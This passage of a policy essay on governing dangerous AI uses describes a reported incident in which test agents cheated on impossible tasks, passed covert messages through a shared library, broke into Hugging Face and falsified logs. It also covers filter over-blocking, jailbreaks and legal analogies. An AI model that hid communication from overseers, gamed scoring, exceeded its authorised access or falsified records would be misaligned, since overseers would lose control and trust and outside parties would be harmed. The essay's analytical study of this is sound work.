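But those tools only found flaws, and a skilled person still had to work out how to exploit them. The Astra models did both, which removes one of the limits on the number of attackers. Defenders can use the same models, and software may again end up safer, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk before then.

Thompson's remedy is harder to defend than his diagnosis. If developers cannot predict which model will be dangerous, officials can't either, and a precautionary ban would have to cover nearly every capable new model. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of such rules where they would stop, and whether they would even restrict researchers' travel. Testing each model before release is a more modest response because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the results, but it would still miss abilities testers had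 not thought to look for.

### When AI acts on its own

AI agents look for ways around obstacles, which neither factories nor bombs do, although both can go wrong. A factory makes what its owners have equipped it to make, and a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. This difference is a problem for both the industrial and the nuclear comparison.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and, it thought, from each other. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been leaving each other messages since May in a software library they all used. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. When the agents overloaded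 the library in early July, the people who repaired it did not understand how the agents had been using it, so they fixed the flaws they knew about, wiped the library and let testing resume. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents gave each other jobs, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

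Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to cheat and get the right answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program checked only the answers, so the attack didn't help them.

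The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. In the reasoning the investigators read, agents that planned to falsify records were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the investigation's records because they were so long, even though agents running that model had done about 5% of the work being investigated. An unreleased research model had done the rest. The researchers warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents' motives too favourably. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say any important removal is marked with a note.

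An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long criticised predictions of technological disaster, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. According to the essay, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, and put the agents in a badly secured environment. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find out what fails. It adds that nobody has clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in models that companies sell with reasonable safeguards.

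Some of the people closest to the case partly agree. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's commercial products would have detected what was happening.

Others find the incident much more frightening. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to run safety at the US government's AI testing agency, argues in a series of lectures that it followed almost the same course as an AI's attempt to seize power. Christiano thinks the main things missing were an ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

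The missing ambition is a very large difference, and Christiano admits that nobody can calculate the chance of a takeover. But the test-flight comparison is too reassuring, because the agents damaged a company that had no part in the test. According to AISI's summary of its September results, GPT-6 Astra also carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI tested Astra before release and with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off, so this finding doesn't contradict what Breakthrough Journal says about commercial products. It does suggest that making models better won't by itself reduce problems of this kind.

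The agents kept looking for another route after OpenAI had blocked the first one. That matters for regulation even if training fully explains it, so regulators don't have to settle whether the agents had wills of their own. Engineers who strengthen a boiler don't have to worry that the steam will look for another way out, but a developer who closes one gap has to assume that an agent may find the next, possibly with help from hundreds of others.

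Some industrial law would still be useful. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, even a careful owner pays for the damage if something dangerous escapes from their land. A court or legislature could apply this rule to a developer whose agents escape from a test, without having to decide what the agents intended.

Inspection would need more rethinking. The investigators found that in about 7% of the agents' records, the agents had made the log show something other than what the computer had done. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Nuclear inspectors have to guard against governments that falsify their accounts, and boiler inspectors against owners who skimp on safety. Inspectors of AI agents would also have to guard against the agents themselves falsifying the records.

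## Can a general model's harmful uses be separated from its useful ones?

Dwarkesh Patel's plan to ban harmful uses of AI and leave the technology alone works only if somebody can tell the harmful uses from the rest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this sound difficult when he compared AI to a factory that makes "cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons all at the same time" in an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson (*What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, 2026).

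Thompson asked why a private company should build something its own chief executive compares to nuclear weapons. Clark answered that the company should find out which of the factory's products nobody should be able to buy, then work with the government to remove them. His example was Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads, to test how much AI models understood about nuclear technology.

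A real factory is easier to govern than Clark's. American car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft in 1942, but the change took months, required new machine tools, and was obvious to any visitor. A model can repair a hospital's software in one request and attack it in the next.

Nuclear weapons are also the easiest example Clark could have chosen. Governments already keep the most important facts secret, and hardly anyone outside government has a good reason to want them, so removing them from a model loses very little. Clark accepts that biology is harder, because some biological capabilities are too dangerous for the public but valuable to researchers.

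A developer can try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model, or keep the ability and limit who can use it. If neither works, courts can still punish people who use the model to do harm.

### Hacking skill comes with coding skill

A program might set aside memory for a 64-character name. If it never checks the length, a longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control of the computer. To find the flaw, somebody has to follow the code, work out what could happen at each step and spot the case the programmer forgot, which is also what programmers do when they look for ordinary bugs.

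Hacking skill tends to grow with coding skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, attributes the model's hacking ability to its coding and reasoning skills. The company says it did not specifically train the model to hack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

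A more promising line to draw is between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI explains that an attacker needs to do both. A defender can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, and until recently models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of V8, and no other model did this even once with the same tools.

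Anthropic employees reported these results, and the company has an interest in its model looking impressive, but academics built the test and checked the results. Epoch AI also looked at about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

A developer could try to train a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them. That limit would probably be hard to maintain, because writing an exploit mostly means trying something, seeing why it failed and trying again, which is also what customers want a coding agent to do. Defenders also use exploits. A company with thousands of suspected flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the best proof.

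This ability already has large benefits. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the total is rough because it comes from a survey of some of the partners, who did not all classify their findings in the same way. But even a much smaller number would be a lot to lose by making a model that couldn't hack.

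### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to remove, because much of it consists of specific facts that a model has to learn from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether leaving those facts out of the data keeps a model from acquiring them.

1. They drew up a list of terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology and searched the training data for them. About 8% of the documents contained at least two.
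2. For one model, they threw all of these documents out. For another, they used a second filter in the last stage of training, which read the suspect documents and let the harmless ones back in.
3. They trained these models from scratch, along with one that read everything. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.
4. They tested what the models knew about biology related to weapons, using questions that are harmless in themselves. Then they tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

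A model could have scored 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

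The filtered models also resisted retraining over 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material, usually failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because their users can remove safeguards added later.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since someone who can retrain a model for a hundred steps can probably do it for thousands. The researchers think getting good training material would be the bigger obstacle.

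More seriously, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them. They answered questions well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Another technique, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped. But no defence the researchers tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can look up anything a model can, so the model may not add much. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring when an agent can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a procedure.

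These models were also small and were tested mainly on factual questions. A frontier model is much more capable and might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers said they were filtering their training data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

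O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other researchers had earlier removed abusive text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering would do little to limit a model's hacking ability, since it can learn most of what it needs from ordinary code.

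Vaccine researchers need some of the papers that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep these papers in a separate database that its model could consult only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given would then be an advantage, but the company would have to decide whom to trust.

### One model with different permissions

Anthropic has continued to sell one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos through versions 5.1 and 5.2. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

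Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which filter for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker Claude model answers it instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers block exploit-writing and most biology research.

Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets its full hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for access to such models.

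Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how the company decides who qualifies for fewer restrictions on hacking. There are three levels:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating attacks and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details.
- **Red Team Access** adds writing exploits and making simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to it. Only organisations can apply. They need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or public credit for finding a flaw, and must confirm that they carry out background checks.
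- **Specialized Access** is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and aircraft software. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and normally allows no more than 25 users.

Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are forbidden at every level. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can look for abuse.

Anthropic tested these levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

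| Level | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The 34 completed attempts are 68% of the total, almost exactly the model's success rate without safeguards. So the account a hacker uses can determine whether the same model is nearly useless or fully capable. The test was small, though. Even if Anthropic's filters let through 6% of such attempts, they would still block all 50 about one time in twenty. The test also measures a model's skill at hacking, so it provides little evidence of how well the filters would stop someone determined to trick them.

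By Fable's first release, testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). A jailbreak still led to the June export controls, and it didn't have to be universal to do so.

### Why filters block harmless work

A filter can be very accurate and still block mostly harmless requests, because attackers are rare. Imagine a million requests about software security, of which 1,000 come from criminals. A filter that catches 99% of the criminals' requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others would have these results:

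Criminal requests blocked = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

Harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

About 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If the filter blocked only one harmless request in a thousand, half of the blocked requests would still be harmless.

The filters' error rates are not public, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said in June that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. In November the company reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with equally robust safeguards. If both claims are right, more than half of the earlier blocks did not improve security. Claude may refuse permitted work even for approved members of the Cyber Verification Program.

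Verification helps because criminals should be rarer among people who have shown who they are, so a developer can block less. But it also means a private company decides who gets the best defences. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large bank can easily produce an annual report and a list of certified staff, but a volunteer who maintains software the bank relies on can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't allow them to use Claude to write exploits.

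Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that a model available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". Most of the world's vulnerable computers belong to people and organisations outside that group.

Another option is to sell the results of the model's work without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws, has been able to use Mythos since August. Business customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification scheme. In Clark's factory analogy, they can buy a car without being allowed to operate the machines. This suits a hospital that wants to know what to fix, but not a researcher who wants to try something new.

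### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a hospital uses an open-source file-sharing program. The hospital's head of security sends the code to an AI model and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider take over the server, and to prove that the attack works. A criminal who wants to hold the hospital's records to ransom sends the same code and the same request. The correct answer is also the same, so a filter that checks only the request and the answer cannot distinguish the criminal from the head of security.

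Other information could, but different people hold it:

| Information | Who holds it | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is and where they work | The user, and the developer if it checks | A criminal can steal an employee's account |
| Whether they may test the hospital's server | The hospital | Both can test the program on their own computers |
| What else they have asked | The developer, if it keeps records | A criminal can use several accounts or models |
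| What they do with the flaw | The program's maintainers, the hospital and perhaps the police | Nobody knows until later |

Under Anthropic's rules, anyone can ask its ordinary models to look for flaws in source code they own. But the model can't tell from the code who owns it, so a head of security and a criminal might both get a list of flaws. Anthropic's filters should stop both when they ask for proof that the flaws can be exploited. The head of security can then get verified, which Anthropic aims to do within two days. The criminal has to steal an account, fake an identity or break the job into requests that look innocent.

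An AI company could notice a suspicious pattern, as Alfred Whitehead's chemical supplier did. For example, one customer might look for flaws in the systems of 40 unrelated hospitals and then ask for help with a ransom note. But to notice such patterns, the company has to keep and examine the records of many innocent customers.

None of this works if the criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, but the hospital and the police would still have evidence of what he did next.

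A court can use that evidence, so it can tell the two people apart much better than a filter can. Breaking into someone's computer without permission is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the attacker used. But a court gets involved only after the attack, and only if the police can identify and reach the attacker.

### How separable the uses are in each field

Developers probably can't remove a model's ability to find the software flaws that hackers exploit without making it worse at programming. Controlling access works fairly well for closed models, and break-ins are legally distinct from authorised tests. But open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so controlling access limits misuse only for a short time.

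Dangerous biological knowledge is more specialised than hacking knowledge, so removing it from a model is more realistic. Current filters are crude, since the public version of Anthropic's best model refuses to help with most biology research. Access controls can let verified scientists use the model for some of that research. Misuse also requires materials and laboratory skill, which are a further obstacle outside the model. Punishing misuse afterwards is a poor substitute for these barriers because it can't undo an epidemic.

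**Fraud.** A model that can write a reminder about an unpaid bill can also write one for a bill that doesn't exist, and the wording may be identical. The developer can't check whether the money is owed, and vetting everyone who wants help with a letter would be absurd. Banks can do more because they see where the money goes and can sometimes stop or reverse a payment. Most individual frauds are also small enough for society to survive while the police respond, though AI could make them far more numerous.

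Mass surveillance, a worry Amodei returns to in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, requires no secret knowledge. A model has to read documents, recognise when two records are about the same person and summarise what it finds. Ordinary office work requires the same abilities.

Checking customers' identities doesn't help much either, because the customer most able to watch a whole population is a government, which would pass any identity check. That leaves rules about what the government may do with the model, and someone outside the agency using it who can find out whether the agency follows them. Anthropic's contract with the Department of War contained such a rule but gave the company no way to check whether the department followed it.

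## How would bans on specific harmful uses work?

Dwarkesh Patel proposes banning specific end uses of AI, but only acts that would be just as unacceptable if a person did them without AI. He also wants laws that limit what the government may do with AI, so that it could not build a surveillance state. He describes these ideas in only a few sentences on the Dwarkesh Podcast and drafts neither kind of law. He admits he doesn't know how to design rules for AI that a power-hungry leader couldn't abuse, which helps explain why he prefers narrow bans.

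Most acts that are unacceptable when a person does them are already crimes, so existing law covers much of the first part of Patel's proposal. The second part would change more, because legislatures often exempt the government from the laws they write for everyone else.

### What a ban has to specify

A ban needs to describe an act that outsiders can recognise. Unlike "misusing AI", which could mean almost anything, "entering a computer system without permission" is clear enough, because the owner can usually say who had permission.

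Legislators drafting a ban also have to specify what an offender must have intended or known. Criminal law commonly distinguishes between intending a result, knowing it will happen, seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway (recklessness), and failing to see a risk one should have seen (negligence). These distinctions rarely matter when a burglar uses a crowbar, since someone who forces a door means to open it. But an AI agent chooses its own methods, so its user may intend the goal without knowing how the agent will reach it.

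Lawmakers must then decide who is liable. It could be the user, the model's developer, or a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own business. They must also consider what evidence a prosecutor could get, and set a penalty big enough to deter the people it covers.

In plain words, a ban on AI-assisted intrusion might read like this:

1. Nobody may use an AI system to enter, damage or block a computer system without permission from someone entitled to give it. Giving an agent a goal counts as using it.
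2. A person is guilty if they intended the intrusion, or knew there was a serious risk of it and unreasonably took that risk.
3. A developer or deployer is guilty only if it meant to help with an intrusion, or knew that a particular customer was committing one and kept serving that customer.
4. The prosecution must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt, including the lack of permission.
5. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if the offender knowingly put lives at risk. Companies pay a fine based on their revenue.

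An extortionist might tell a coding agent that a hospital has hired him to test its security, then have it copy and encrypt the patient records. He is guilty because he intended the intrusion, but the developer is not, because it believed his story. His use of an agent doesn't change the verdict, and finding him is as difficult for the police as it usually is.

Bans on specific harmful uses are harder to apply when an AI agent does something harmful that its user didn't ask for. Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack its own network, and she tells an agent to reach the payroll database. The agent finds a password that also opens the computers of an outside payroll firm, and uses it to get in. The company had no right to permit that. The tester is probably innocent if she told the agent which systems were off limits and watched what it did, but probably guilty if she had seen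 it stray before and still left it running overnight. Under a ban that required intent, she would be acquitted either way, and people would have a reason not to look too closely at what their agents were doing.

The third case is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it. One team had noticed some of their messages to each other in May, but that doesn't show that anyone knew they might attack another company. On the public facts, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any one person was reckless, and the agents can't stand trial. The draft therefore deals well with criminals, tolerably with careless testers and hardly at all with accidents, which should be covered by duties on developers.

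### What American law already covers

The extortionist is already breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act forbids getting information by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code. It also covers attempts and conspiracies.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, was one of the first people convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. Someone who sends an AI agent to break into one system today, and finds that it has damaged fifty, would be in much the same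 position.

The security tester's case is different because she never intended any unauthorised access. The draft's main addition to American law is to make recklessness enough for a conviction.

Even the meaning of permission was not settled until 2021, when the Act had been in force for 35 years. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reason. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people who broke their employers' computer rules. So a ban that sounds narrow can still let prosecutors bring a wide range of cases until a court reads it strictly.

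The Act does little about developers. Victims can use it to sue an intruder, but not to sue over negligently designed software. Britain is stricter with suppliers. Its Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Taken literally, that might cover anyone who publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, since they can be fairly sure that somebody will misuse it. Prosecutors avoid such results by following guidance on dual-use tools, under which they consider, for example, whether a tool was made mainly for crime. This is sensible, but it leaves officials with the kind of discretion that Patel wants to take away.

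American law on biological weapons applies well before an attack. It is a crime to develop, make or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt it, and the maximum sentence is life. Since 2001 it has also been a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to hurt anyone. The rule for smallpox is stricter, and anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the virus without official authority faces at least 25 years in prison, whatever their reason. A person who used a model's help to do any of these things would be just as guilty. The model's developer would be guilty only if it had known what that person was doing, and it wouldn't know that just from offering a model that explains virology to a million people.

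Congress wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 with AI-made sexual images specifically in mind. The Act, which EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* calls a landmark, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act also forbids threatening to publish these images, but it doesn't forbid making the software that produces them.

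### Europe's list of banned practices

The European Union has gone furthest in banning specific uses of AI. The original bans, listed in Article 5 of its AI Act, have applied since 2 February 2025. According to Andrews' *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*, they include manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting their age, disability or poverty, scoring them for their social conduct, predicting who will commit crimes, building face databases from scraped pictures, and reading emotions at work or in school. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) adds that, with narrow exceptions, police may not use live biometric scanning to identify people in public places, and that the Act bans only some kinds of predictive policing.

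These practices are mostly things that companies, employers and police forces might do to people with less power, and none is a cyberattack or a weapon. The Act deals with hacking and biological weapons through duties on the developers of the most advanced models, not through Article 5. So even the lawmakers most willing to ban uses of AI did not rely on those bans for the dangers that people compare to nuclear weapons.

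In July 2026 the EU added two practices to the list: making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and making child sexual abuse material. It acted because of X's chatbot, Grok, which users began using in late December 2025 to undress photographs of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Seck and Maier point out gaps in two existing laws, neither of which was aimed at the tool itself. The Digital Services Act covers such images only once somebody shares them on a platform, and a directive that EU countries must put into national law by 2027 makes it a crime to produce them and then make them public.

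The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms. Their wording, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), answers most of the questions that the intrusion draft had to answer:

- A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Accidental results don't count.
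- A provider breaks the law by selling or releasing a system intended for that purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if the system makes such material in a way that is foreseeable and repeatable, without much technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers covers websites that advertise undressing people in photographs, and also general image models that will do so on request because they have no filter. If a model has good filters and a user defeats them, the user is at fault, although the provider must then take reasonable steps to correct the problem. Developers may still build models that can make realistic images. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said the ban was about purpose and use, "not the technology itself" (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but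 Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

But the rule about foreseeable misuse is more than an end-use ban. It is a product safety standard, and it applies even to a company that never wanted anyone to make these images. Lawmakers probably had little choice, since a ban on use alone would have meant pursuing thousands of users one at a time. The Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so such a ban may not even apply to a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate at home, and ordinary criminal law has to deal with him.

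Consent is also difficult to prove or disprove, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. The regulation requires providers of systems designed for intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher whom Soares interviewed, wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. Placing the burden there is reasonable when the penalty is a fine on a business that could have kept records, but it is harder to accept in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove every part of the offence.

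### How well Europe has enforced its bans

For a long time, hardly anyone was in place to enforce the bans in Article 5. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement from August 2025, when the provisions on fines took effect. But according to a European Commission report, the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans did. EU countries were supposed to appoint their regulators by August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries.

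The Commission's AI Office made its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these as questions about general-purpose models and their training data, not about forbidden practices. The Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate X over Grok in January, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 December it used the same law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. No fine under Article 5 seems to be public yet.

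Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the new ban took effect, according to a German think tank's research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day is too soon to judge the ban, although the sites' operators had known the date for months.

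The penalties may also be weaker than they look. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, less than a month's takings. Regulators can also order a product off the market. For a small website based outside Europe, that power probably matters more than the fine when regulators use it through app stores, search engines and payment companies.

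### Chemical weapons and the limits of banning use

Chemical weapons show how a ban on use compares with a ban that also covers making and keeping the weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was close to a pure end-use ban. It forbade chemical and bacteriological warfare but let countries make and store the weapons, so a government that decided to break the ban could already have them. Many countries joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. Italy and Iraq had both accepted the Protocol, yet Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s. The European powers kept large stocks throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, but fear of retaliation explains this at least as well as the law does.

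The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Because industry needs many toxic chemicals, the convention uses a general-purpose criterion, which treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and is held in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

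Phosgene shows how a ban can depend on what a substance is for. It was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A factory that holds 50 tonnes and uses that much every week to make plastic has a permitted purpose and a quantity that fits it. If an army stores 50 tonnes next to empty artillery shells, the phosgene is a chemical weapon, even if nobody has fired any of it.

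Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look:

| Schedule | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, which has almost no peaceful use | A country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and one step from mustard gas | Plants above set amounts must report and accept inspection |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plants must report if they make over 30 tonnes a year, and accept inspection above 200 |

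The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even if the chemical isn't on the treaty's schedules. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. It made Novichok illegal as a weapon when Russian agents used the nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although members didn't add that family of chemicals to the schedules until the following year. New methods will appear much more often in AI, so a law that bans harmful uses would do better to define the forbidden purpose than to list forbidden techniques.

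The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which governments modelled on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note. They make routine visits and investigate alleged attacks. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria is the worst failure. It joined in 2013 and gave up a large arsenal, but then went on attacking its own people with chlorine and with sarin it had not declared. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because water companies and factories everywhere use it. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

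The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses almost the same test of purpose and quantity. It bans developing, producing and keeping biological weapons, and members have since confirmed that it also bans using them. But nobody inspects members' compliance. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Defectors revealed the scale of the programme a decade later, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

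The two treaties differ in more than inspection. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and most armies had lost interest in poison gas. Inspectors might also have missed Biopreparat, since a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. But the Soviet government could not have run a programme of that size so confidently if foreign experts had been entitled to visit.

Banning production and possession also lets the police act before an attack. In late 1994 Japanese police found traces of sarin production near a compound belonging to Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult. The police moved slowly, partly because making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The next month, parliament banned making and possessing it.

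A ban this broad can be used against people it was never meant for. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, put irritating chemicals on the car door and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was not peaceful. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction and said Congress had not meant the law to cover a local assault, but Patel would be right to point out that prosecutors had tried to use it for one.

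Only half of the general-purpose criterion transfers to AI. A law can be based on what somebody intends to do with a model, but AI has no equivalent of a suspicious quantity. A copy of a general model nearly always has an innocent explanation, unlike a tonne of sarin. A possession offence could still work for something narrower, such as a model that somebody has retrained on malware to sell to criminals, or an agent already loaded with stolen passwords and a list of targets. These are more like chemical shells in a depot than phosgene in a factory, because they have already been prepared for a harmful use.

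### Laws that limit surveillance

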